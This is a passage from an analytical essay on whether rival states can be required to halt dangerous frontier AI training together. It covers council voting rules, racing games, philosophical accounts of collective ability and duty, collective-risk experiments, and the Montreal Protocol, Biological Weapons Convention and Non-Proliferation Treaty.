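List also describes rules that reach a compromise by selecting the consistent set of answers that differs least from the members' votes. In the treaty case these rules produce a three-way tie, because A's, B's and C's answers each differ from the other two members' answers in four places in total.

### Asking experts

The council could also delegate a question, for example by having a technical panel decide whether safeguards are adequate while the states vote on whether training has passed the threshold. If the panel finds the safeguards inadequate, both conditions hold and training stops. Otherwise, training continues. This gives up the equal treatment of members and questions, because only the panel's view counts on the safeguards.

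Delegation works only if the states don't also vote separately on stopping. Otherwise the panel might find the safeguards inadequate, a majority might find that training has passed the threshold, and B and C might still vote to continue. The panel could also contradict itself if several experts voted on several connected questions. List gives the example of climate experts who decide by majority that carbon dioxide will reach a certain level and that this would cause a certain amount of warming, but also that the warming won't happen. The panel can avoid this problem if it votes on only a single yes-or-no question.

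If a panel of independent experts made the finding on safeguards, B would have a harder time manipulating it, though governments could still try to influence who sits on the panel. List and Pettit suggest more limited delegation, such as an authority that steps in only when the members' votes conflict, or one whose rulings members can appeal. States might accept either more readily than a panel whose decisions are final.

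### Requiring a supermajority

The remaining option is to accept an answer only if a large majority supports it. List and Pettit report that if members vote on *k* questions, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. The treaty raises three questions, so each answer needs more than two thirds of the council's votes.

Each answer the council accepts has the support of more than two thirds of its members, so fewer than a third don't support it. Three groups of that size can't include every member, so if the council accepts three answers, at least one member must support all of them. The council could accept "threshold passed", "safeguards inadequate" and "no stop" together only if some member held all three views, and no consistent member does.

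With three states, however, more than two thirds means all three. None of the answers in the table has unanimous support, so the council decides nothing. List and Pettit say a group that could act only when its members largely agreed would usually be in "suspended animation". If training continues until the council orders a stop, the deadlock also gives B and C what they wanted.

In a larger council of ten states, seven votes are enough. But suppose that seven states accept p and a different combination of seven accepts q, with only four states in both groups. The council then accepts both conditions, but neither "stop" nor "no stop" gets seven votes. Its decisions are consistent, but it hasn't drawn the obvious conclusion from them. List and Pettit's solution is for the group to accept whatever follows from its decisions. Training would then stop with the support of only four of the ten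 states. If the treaty had three conditions instead of two, the threshold would rise to more than three quarters.

Dietrich and List allow different thresholds for different answers and work out which combinations avoid contradictions. For A, B and C, their inequalities leave only one combination that lets the council answer every question by a separate vote without contradicting itself. The council accepts p, accepts q or orders a stop only if all three states agree, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Any one state can therefore block a finding of danger, much as a permanent member can block a UN Security Council resolution.

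The cautious version of this rule, in which one state is enough to establish p, q or a stop, can produce inconsistent decisions. One state might accept only p and another only q, while all three states oppose the stop. The council would then accept both conditions but unanimously refuse to act on them. States that want to err on the side of caution therefore cannot vote on all three questions separately. One option is to let a single state establish either condition and have the treaty's rule decide whether training stops.

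*Local Supermajorities* (Cariani 2015) explores rules whose threshold depends partly on the group's opinions. It discusses the principle that if a majority of members accept exactly the same set of answers, the group should accept them too. That principle would help if two states agreed about everything and a third was blocking them, but it doesn't help with A, B and C, because no two of them give the same set of answers.

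### Whether the theorem refutes group agency

The theorem shows that no council can satisfy all six conditions at once. It doesn't show that a council can't make decisions coherent enough to count as its own, which is what the sceptic needs. Premise-based voting gives A, B and C a consistent answer to every question, and so does voting in a fixed order. The theorem is a serious constraint on voting rules, since most people would like a council to treat all its members alike and all its questions alike, but a group can give up some of this and still be an agent.

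The argument would also prove too much, because parliaments, courts and company boards vote on connected questions and the theorem applies to them as well. If it showed that such bodies can't be agents, it would cast doubt on whether A, B and C are agents, at least if they are governed by parliaments or cabinets that vote. That would be a problem for the sceptic, who accepts that states can have duties.

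A council can also have the rough coherence that Collins requires without a rule that excludes every possible contradiction. If it noticed that it had accepted both conditions for a stop but rejected the stop itself, reopening one of the three questions would be enough.

Consistency disadvantages the states that would have won under a different rule. Under premise-based voting, B and C have to stop training even though they outnumber A. The council's decision would be coherent, but the sceptic can still doubt that B and C would obey it.

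## Whether states with reasons to race can be required to stop together

Whether B and C would obey the council depends partly on what each would gain by disobeying. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is one way to work this out. A simple model leaves out C and has A and B each choose either to restrain frontier training or to race, without knowing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

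| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains, state A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by restraining. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained.

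The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. For a single round only their order matters, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes about a similar table, but the calculations below also depend on their sizes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The calculations also assume that each state acts as a single agent, knows both states' payoffs, cares only about its own, and can choose only racing or restraint.

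A vote in the council changes none of these payoffs. If the council orders a stop and B has no other reason to comply, B still gains by ignoring the order.

### Repeated rounds and late discovery

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose that A and B play the game indefinitely, and that each shows restraint until it discovers that the other has raced, then races forever. If discovery takes *k* rounds, a state that cheats gets 5 in each of the first *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that.

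Whether cheating pays depends on how much the states care about the future. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. Permanent restraint is then worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth (5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Restraint pays at least as well as cheating if

3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which means δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

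A state that cheats gains 5 − 3 in each round before discovery, and its payoff falls by 5 − 1 afterwards. The discount factor has to be at least 0.50 if discovery takes one round, 0.71 if it takes two and 0.84 if it takes four. An agreement between patient states can therefore fail if their inspectors are slow to discover cheating, even if it would hold between fairly impatient states with faster inspectors.

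The discount factor also has to reflect the chance that the rivalry ends. Suppose each round lasts a year and both governments value next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's. The agreement could survive even if cheating took 13 years to discover. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance each year that the rivalry ends for good, the discount factor drops to about 0.86, and the agreement can survive only if cheating is discovered within four years.

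Cheating itself might end the rivalry. If two years of secret training gave B a lead that A could not close, A's threat to start racing in the third year would not deter B. In a related result from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI, verification slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable.

Repeated interaction makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, even when states are patient and have good inspectors. If each state expects the other to race in every round, its best response is to race in every round too.

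### Treaties that nobody enforces

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) used two models to study this problem for environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce. The first jointly determines how many countries sign, what they agree to and what the non-signatories do. The second is an infinitely repeated game in which the agreement must be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that after a breach, the countries must not all prefer to skip the punishment and resume cooperating.

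The threat to race forever fails this condition. Once A has caught B cheating, both get 1 per round if A carries out its threat and 3 per round if they resume cooperating. B can foresee that they will resume cooperating, so the threat may not deter B from cheating.

A different punishment would work. The agreement could require B, once caught, to restrain for one round while A races, after which both restrain again. A would carry out this punishment because it gets 5 instead of 3. If discovery takes one round, B gets 5 and then 0 by cheating, or 3 and then 3 by complying, so it will keep the agreement if δ is at least 2/3. B must therefore be more patient than when both states believed the threat to race forever, which required a δ of only 0.50. This punishment is also odd for AI, because A would punish dangerous training by doing some of its own. Trade sanctions or the loss of access to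 chips would make more sense, but modelling them requires a game with more options.

Both of Barrett's models imply that when many countries share the resource, treaties can do little to improve on what those countries would do anyway. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes his prediction that treaties will be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow, and adds that climate negotiations have repeatedly confirmed it. But Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that the number of countries above which cooperation fails depends on the problem, with three being too many for some problems and even 200 being a small number for others.

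This leaves room for optimism about AI, since only a few states host frontier training, but Barrett's result about three countries gives reason not to assume that a small group will cooperate. Also, while a country that stays out of a climate treaty still benefits from everyone else's cuts, a state that stays out of an agreement to stop dangerous training may destroy the benefit for everyone, including itself.

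### When racing could be catastrophic for the racer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team can speed up its work by relaxing its safety precautions, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* explains. The paper examines the equilibrium, where no team gains by being the only one to change its precautions. It concludes that extra teams and extra enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the teams can also be in more danger if they know more about each other.

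The teams in that model choose how careful to be, but they can't choose to stop. To include that option, we can return to A and B and suppose that if either races, there is a probability *d* of a catastrophe that lowers each one's payoff by 20. Joint restraint is still worth 3 to each. Racing alone is worth 5 − 20*d*, restraining alone −20*d*, and racing together 1 − 20*d* each. If *d* is 0.2, the payoffs are as follows.

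| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| A races | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B restrains, A now prefers to restrain too whenever 3 is more than 5 − 20*d*, which means whenever *d* is above 0.1. If B races, A still prefers to race, because the danger exists whatever A does and racing at least gains it 1. So there are two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. This is an assurance problem, in which each party would cooperate if it were confident enough that the others would.

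We can calculate how confident A has to be that B will restrain. Compared with racing, restraint leaves A better off by 20*d* − 2 if B restrains and worse off by 1 if B races. If *p* is the probability that B restrains, restraint is A's best choice when *p*(20*d* − 2) is at least 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be at least 1/(20*d* − 1). A therefore needs to think there is at least a one-in-two chance that B will restrain if *d* is 0.15, and at least a one-in-three chance if *d* is 0.2.

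Even a danger too small to change the kind of game makes a repeated agreement easier to keep. If *d* is 0.05 and the catastrophe is treated as a loss after which play continues, δᵏ has to be at least 1/4. If discovery takes four rounds, the discount factor then has to be at least 0.71 instead of 0.84.

Here *d* has to be each government's own estimate of the probability. Suppose A's estimate is 0.2 and B's is 0.05. Racing is still B's best choice whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, even though it thinks both would be better off if both held back. Agreement about the danger may therefore matter as much as trust, and inspecting data centres won't produce that agreement.

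*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a problem of this kind. It calls this a "trust dilemma" and doubts that any realistic commitment between states could change their payoffs when they believe their survival is at stake. If so, an agreement can at most convince each state that the others are holding back. That would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state would race even if it were certain of the other's restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and calculates how high the costs must be for different combinations of these choices to serve the states' interests. The 0.1 above is a threshold of the same sort.

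*Strategic Preemption* is more pessimistic. In its model the winner takes nearly everything, and rational players may deploy AGI early even when they expect a net loss from doing so. The paper calls the conditions under which this happens a "suicide region", which grows as the risk of catastrophe rises. The game with A and B has a milder version of this problem. With *d* at 0.2, each state gets −3 when both race, but neither can do better by stopping alone. Raising *d* makes the outcome worse without giving either state a reason to stop alone, because a catastrophe harms A whether or not A races.

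The size of the prize for racing alone also matters. If it were 20 instead of 5, racing would remain the best choice whatever the other did until *d* rose above 0.85. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If B would notice A's racing and quickly follow, A could not collect the 5 for long.

A penalty that falls only on the state that races works differently from a shared catastrophe. In the original game, a penalty of more than 2 for racing would make restraint each state's best choice, whatever the other did. *Strategic Preemption* similarly also finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. Courts can impose liability on companies, but it is harder to see who would impose it on A or B.

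These results also depend on the assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two. Armstrong and colleagues' finding about extra teams gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 if one state races but 0.3 if both do. If B races, A gets −4 by restraining itself and −5 by racing, so A should restrain itself even if it is sure that B won't. Whether a second racer adds much danger is an empirical question. If it adds enough, states may not need to trust each other in order to stop.

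### More than two states

If C is included again, a single racer is enough to cause the danger, and *d* is 0.2, then A gains from restraint only if B and C both restrain. The probability that both will restrain therefore has to be at least one third. If their choices are independent, A has to think each is at least 58% likely to restrain, since 0.58 × 0.58 is about one third. With ten states, A has to think each of the other nine is at least 89% likely to restrain.

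Assuming that states act independently may overstate how much confidence is required in each member of a large group. If states tend to keep or abandon an agreement together, for example because they all rely on the same inspectors, the required confidence in each is closer to one third, regardless of how many there are. Evidence from experiments and past treaties is needed to determine how often people show restraint under such conditions.

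### Unwilling or unable

The payoffs in a game represent what each state wants, so proving that racing is a state's best choice shows only that a rational state with those preferences won't stop. The sceptic must show that it *can't* stop, because only inability cancels a duty.

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argues that the fact that people won't do something doesn't show that they can't. He rejects the complaint that socialist theories of justice are false because people are too selfish to live up to them. He says that nobody would be surprised if people never became very good, and that this thought makes sense only if there is a standard they fail to meet. His test of ability is close to Lawford-Smith's, except that the person must try and not give up. By this test, someone who never helps his neighbour because he doesn't care about her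 is still able to help her.

By this test, A can stop the dangerous training at home if its government controls the data centres. The payoff of 5 it could get by racing is a temptation to continue, but it doesn't prevent A from stopping.

The sceptic could reply that A can't bring itself to stop. Perhaps any government that proposed a halt would lose power. Estlund denies that being unable to muster the will to do something cancels the requirement to do it. Some men may be unable to stand being at a business meeting with a woman, but they still have a duty not to exclude her. He allows that such an inability can excuse people from blame. If someone could save lives only by crossing a glass bridge high above a canyon, and fear stops her, she may not be to blame, although she still ought to have crossed. She has no such excuse if she would have crossed to save a cat. Likewise, a government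 that shuts down data centres whenever electricity runs short can't plausibly say that it is unable to bring itself to shut them down for safety.

Estlund claims that someone who can't bring herself to do something may still be able to do it. David Wiens objects in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* that an agent might make a good-faith effort to overcome her lack of motivation and still fail. He concludes that justice can't demand what people aren't likely enough to be motivated to do. Estlund (2015) defends his claim in *Reply to Wiens*. Nicholas Southwood thinks that Estlund's original objection fails, but that it points to another way of reaching Estlund's conclusion.

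For states, part of this dispute depends on whether the agent being judged is the state or one of its officials. Suppose that A's president campaigns for a halt to training and parliament votes it down. The president was unable to stop the training, but A as a state was unwilling, because parliament's vote is one of the ways in which A makes decisions.

Other states may also have no acceptable way to change A's mind. Estlund notes that even if cutting off thieves' hands would end theft, we shouldn't do it, and theft would still be wrong. Similarly, if only a war would make A stop training, the others might have no right to start one, but A's training would be just as wrong.

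Estlund (2020) says in *Precis of Utopophobia* that a theory of justice can be true even if no society will ever live up to it, but that this is no defence of practical proposals. In the 2011 paper, he calls an institutional proposal worthless if it ignores how people will behave. So it could be true that the three states ought to stop, even if a treaty that relied on their goodwill would be a bad one.

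His argument also has a gap when we apply it to groups. He assumes that a society can meet a standard *only if* its members are able to do what is necessary. It doesn't follow that a group is able whenever its members are. *Feasibility* argues that some collective requirements that look feasible aren't, and proposes a revised test. Collins's account of ability better supports the claim that the three states can stop together. She accepts that a pianist and a flautist who have never met are able to play a duet, and A, B and C know each other much better than those musicians do.

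### How one state's refusal affects the others

Suppose that C refuses to stop the training, although it easily could. C's refusal doesn't excuse C. A and B can't end the danger on their own, so they have no duty to end it. But they are unable because C is unwilling, and all three states together are still able to end it, since each could do its part. The sceptic therefore can't generalise from A and B to the whole group.

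Even if all three states ought to stop, it doesn't follow that A ought to stop whatever the others do. Estlund borrows an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter about a professor who ought to accept a request to review a book and then write the review. Since he would never write it, many people think he ought to decline. That he ought to do both things doesn't settle whether he ought to do only one of them. A halt by all three states also combines several acts, and A can carry out only its own.

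In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) works out what a group's duty requires of each member in such cases. In one example, four men who run a furniture removal company drop a piano on a child, and it takes all four to lift it. One of them, Kewa, knows that the other three can't bear to see a child suffer and will run away. Lawford-Smith argues that Kewa has a duty to do his share unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others won't do theirs, so he has no duty to strain at the piano alone.

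The exception depends on how the members' contributions combine:

- If every contribution does some good, each member should do a share whatever the others do.
- If the group needs everyone, a member should do a share unless she reasonably believes that somebody else won't.
- If the group needs only some of its members, she should do a share unless she reasonably believes that enough others will.
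- If too many helpers would do harm, she should do a share unless she reasonably believes that so many others will help that she would only get in the way.

In the simplified case, stopping works only if A, B and C all stop, so A may continue if it reasonably believes that C will continue. But if A could delay or reduce the danger by stopping alone, it should stop even if C never does. A government that says "there is no point in stopping alone" is therefore making a factual claim about AI development, and its duty depends on whether that claim is true.

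The belief also has to be reasonable. If the other three men have already bent down and are waiting at their corners of the piano, Kewa can't escape his duty by refusing to believe that they will lift. Similarly, if B and C had closed the relevant data centres and let A's inspectors in, A could no longer use distrust as an excuse.

Lawford-Smith doesn't say how likely a refusal by others has to be before a member may decline to do its part. The one-in-three figure from the game marks the point at which A would lose by restraining, but A's interests don't settle what it ought to do. Nor does the two states' total payoff. By that standard, A should restrain even if it were sure that B would race, because B gains 4 from racing alone while A loses only 1. Few people would think that A owes its rival that. The right standard seems to fall between these two, requiring A to accept some risk for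 everyone's safety but not to make a sacrifice that it knows will protect nobody.

On Lawford-Smith's view, a group can be to blame even when none of its members is. If each of the four men reasonably believes that the others will run, each fulfils his duty without touching the piano, but the company still fails in its duty to lift it. She admits that this looks strange, as if eight people had each eaten their slice of a cake and there was cake left over. But the alternative would require Kewa to push at a piano that won't move. Her conclusion applies to A, B and C only if they have a council or something like it, because she denies that unorganised groups have duties.

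Members could try to exploit the exception by agreeing that none of them will do their part, which gives each excellent evidence that the others won't act. Governments that loudly assure one another that they will never slow down come close to doing this. Lawford-Smith says that members who conspire in this way are to blame for the conspiracy but not for later failing to act. Her answer would not satisfy Wringe, who makes a similar complaint about Felix Pinkert's view. He thinks that a weighty duty should not be easy to escape, even if escaping it is itself wrong.

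Lawford-Smith counts trying to persuade the others as part of each member's share. Kewa has to be ready to lift and also try to get the others to lift. So governments that reasonably distrust each other have not yet done their part if they have not tried to change the situation.

Whether a state can be required to try to stop the race depends partly on how risky trying is. Lawford-Smith says that the German army could not have overthrown Hitler, because a soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in an informer and been killed. For her, that danger is enough to make the army unable to act, even if nobody physically restrained the soldiers. A government that stops its own training in the hope that others will follow also seriously risks falling behind. But a government that proposes a joint halt, or offers to accept inspectors if its rivals do, risks little more than embarrassment.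 Distrust is therefore a better excuse for not stopping first than for not making either offer.

Pinkert's account of joint ability allows for this kind of gradual progress. As Wringe sets it out, agents who can't do something together now may still be able to take a step that makes them able to do it later. A, B and C may be unable to halt training today because none trusts the others. But they may be able to hold talks, which could lead to a trial inspection, and that could give each of them enough confidence to stop. Pinkert adds that the agents must believe that each step will lead to the next. Wringe rejects this condition, partly because we don't excuse individuals who fail to think of a step they could have taken. Suppose a father has promised to bring his son a birthday present from a trip, and it never occurs to him that he has a free half-day in which to buy one. He could have bought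 it, and he should have thought of doing so. Similarly, a government that has never looked for a route to a joint halt can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't see one.

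## What experiments and past treaties show about joint restraint

No group of states has yet agreed to halt frontier AI training. Evidence on how often groups in a similar position manage to stop together therefore has to come from laboratory games played for money and from treaties about other dangers.

### How likely the disaster has to be

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that many later experiments adapt. In it, 180 students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, or €20 per player, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, the group faced a 90%, 50% or 10% risk of losing all that money, with ten groups assigned to each risk level. Five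 groups reached the target at 90% risk, one did at 50% and none did at 10%.

The groups facing the 10% risk may have judged their situation correctly. Players who share the cost of the target equally keep €20 each. If nobody pays, each player keeps on average €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. So only the groups facing the 90% risk clearly stood to lose by failing to cooperate. Similarly, if governments that think an AI catastrophe is unlikely don't agree on a halt, we learn little about whether they could.

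More recent groups have done better. Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, ran a version in Bonn with 312 participants, most of them students, in 52 groups of six. A group that missed the target lost 90% of its remaining money for certain, which costs the same on average as a 90% risk of losing everything. In the basic version, 88% of groups succeeded, although the players couldn't communicate. In two other versions, players also had a 20% chance of losing all their money whatever the group did. In theory, this added risk makes cautious people less willing to contribute, but 88% and 94% of those groups succeeded. This is mildly encouraging evidence that governments could cooperate on AI while also facing risks such as war or recession.

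Success rates depend heavily on the details of the game. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played online in groups of four at a 50% risk. When players could contribute any whole number of coins from 0 to 4 per round, 91% of groups reached the target, compared with one in ten in Milinski and colleagues' experiment at the same risk. Differences between versions of the same experiment are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves, which don't give the chance that governments will cooperate.

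In other versions of their game, Terrucha and colleagues had each player program an artificial agent in advance and let it play all ten rounds. These players contributed more often, but when they had a wider choice of contributions, their groups succeeded less often than groups whose members played the rounds themselves. Players couldn't correct an agent partway through the game if its instructions were slightly wrong. A treaty that fixed each state's responses in advance might have the same weakness.

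### Not knowing where the danger begins

In these games, everyone knows how much the group has to contribute, but nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before training it becomes dangerous. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. The experiment divided 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive chips at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

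The four versions of the game differed in what the players knew:

| What the players knew | Chips needed | Loss per player if the group fell short | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold but not loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss but not threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

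Uncertainty about the threshold severely undermined cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not, perhaps because even the smallest possible loss was large enough to make cooperation worthwhile. When players knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, whereas about four in five bought fewer when they didn't know it.

Not knowing the threshold turns an assurance problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, as the payoffs show. Suppose the group has already bought more than 100 chips and the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. One more chip then reduces the probability of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, and also earns each of them €0.05. An expensive chip is therefore worth €2 to the ten players together but only €0.20 to the player who pays €1 for it. By contrast, if the threshold is known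 to be 150, a player whose chip takes the group from 149 to 150 saves herself €15.

By the same arithmetic, if the threshold lies somewhere in a range of *w* chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 to its buyer, which exceeds its price of €1 only if *w* is below about 16. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg kept the same prices but varied the range. No group avoided disaster when the range was 100, 30 or 20 chips wide, but four in ten did when it was 10.

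Governments might hope to learn where the danger lies as they approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people at an Australian university, who played ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew throughout that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, but halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

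| Information about the threshold | Average contribution per group | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning made no real difference. The precise one seems to have improved the groups' chance of avoiding disaster, but with only ten groups per version, the improvement could have been due to luck. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe, though this would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120.

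The groups behind the 42% figure came close to what a perfectly cooperative group would have done. Guaranteeing safety would have taken $240, all the money the players had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a perfectly cooperative group would have contributed about $107 and accepted a 56% chance of disaster. So repeated play seems to have helped people cooperate, and most of the remaining danger came from how expensive safety was.

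For AI, this research suggests that better measurements of dangerous capabilities could help governments cooperate, but that a vague warning may achieve little. It also raises a problem for treaties that set their own threshold, such as an amount of computing power, because governments will be afraid to exceed it only if they believe the danger starts there. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which counts AI among these dilemmas, adds that misinformation can create uncertainty about a threshold. A company that wanted to continue training might only need to keep experts' estimates far apart, rather than prove that the training was safe.

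### Unequal players and promises

The states in an AI agreement would start out unequal. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) studied inequality with 240 students in groups of six. It used the €120 target and a 50% risk, but a computer made everyone's contributions in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, the computer took €2 per round from each player. In the unequal groups, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the others, which left the "poor" players with €28 each and the "rich" ones with all €40. In half of the groups, players could twice announce how much they planned to contribute, but these pledges were not binding.

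| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

Inequality seems to have made cooperation harder, and announcements seem to have removed most of that effect, though the numbers are again small. Players largely kept their word, and after the second announcement, groups contributed almost exactly what they had promised.

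If all six players paid equally in the remaining rounds, the poor gained nothing on average by cooperating, because they would end with €14 if the group succeeded and had an even chance of keeping €28 if nobody paid. The group's success therefore depended on the rich paying more, and paying early. In the first round in which players could choose, rich players contributed an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Players' views of fairness also followed their interests, with 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreeing that the rich should contribute more.

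It isn't obvious which states count as rich in the case of AI. States that host frontier training have gained most from it so far, so other states may expect them to make the first sacrifice. But a leading state that stops first gives up some of its lead, whereas a rich player who contributed early ended up about as well off as the others. The announcements may be easier to apply to AI. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups. Communication didn't change the behavior of committed free riders, but it helped cooperative players persist when the group fell behind.

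### What carries over to governments

The problem with uncertain thresholds doesn't depend on who is playing, though most of the players in these experiments were students who could lose about the price of a restaurant meal. Any player who pays the whole cost of a contribution and receives a small part of the benefit has a reason to hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg also avoided mentioning climate change to their participants, so their results don't reflect attitudes to the climate.

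The small stakes in their game may even make the results too pessimistic. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, an expensive chip would be worth its price to the buyer even when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. A government that believed an AI catastrophe would be vastly worse than what it would give up by holding back could therefore have good reason to do so without knowing where the danger began.

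In other ways, the games make cooperation easier than it would be between states. Contributions are added together, so a generous player can make up for a mean one, but A can't make up for C's dangerous training by stopping more thoroughly. A player who contributes nothing gets a few more euros than the others but no power over them. The computer also reports every contribution truthfully, while governments would need inspectors. And each student decides alone, whereas a president who pledges a halt still needs parliament's support and may find that the companies have moved their training abroad.

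Governments also have options that the students lacked. The students could send each other a few numbers, but couldn't sign a contract, pay each other to contribute or punish anyone who broke a promise. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of a threshold isn't enough to make countries cooperate, a treaty has to supply the incentive. States have tried to secure restraint in different ways with the following three treaties.

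| | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Ban biological weapons | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons |
| In force since | 1989 | 1975 | 1970 |
| Members | 198 | Nearly 190 | 191 |
| Checks | Members report their own figures; scientists measure the air | No inspectors | Inspectors visit members that have renounced nuclear weapons |
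| Pressure to comply | Trade restrictions and funding | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Referral to the UN Security Council |

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem by restricting trade in the chemicals it controls between members and non-members. When few countries belong to such a treaty, a country that stays out loses little trade, because it can still trade with the many other non-members. It loses more as more countries join. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that once the lost trade outweighs the gains from free riding, every country wants to belong, provided it is confident that the others will.

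The treaty also made joining cheaper for developing countries. It gave them longer to comply, and since the early 1990s richer members have paid them several billion dollars towards the cost of switching to other chemicals. This resembles what the rich players did in Tavoni and colleagues' successful groups, although governments wrote this help into the treaty instead of relying on goodwill.

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol. Members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition around 2040. The best-known breach involved CFC-11, which members were supposed to stop producing by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese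 authorities acted against illegal producers. The treaty is still working, and in 2016 its members extended it to a group of powerful greenhouse gases.

It is harder to say how much the treaty's design contributed to this success. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the United States had banned most aerosol sprays containing these chemicals in the 1970s, well before the treaty. Countries could give up the chemicals and still have refrigerators and spray cans. An AI treaty would be in a similar position only if safer kinds of training could provide most of what states and companies want from the dangerous kind.

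### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union, a founding member, secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but couldn't prove it, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

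That was 17 years after the treaty came into force. If violations took that long to discover in the repeated game with A and B, an agreement could last only if each state valued next year's payoffs at least 96% as much as this year's.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the system wouldn't detect violations and would expose commercial secrets and its own defensive research. Companies and governments could raise the same objections to inspections of AI laboratories. In 2022, members set up a working group to consider verification, among other things, but the convention still has no inspectors.

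The Biological Weapons Convention may have contributed to restraint. No government today openly claims a right to have biological weapons, though most have probably never wanted them. Without inspections, nobody can measure compliance, so we can't tell how much of this restraint is real or how much is due to the treaty.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives its members unequal duties. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them for now but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

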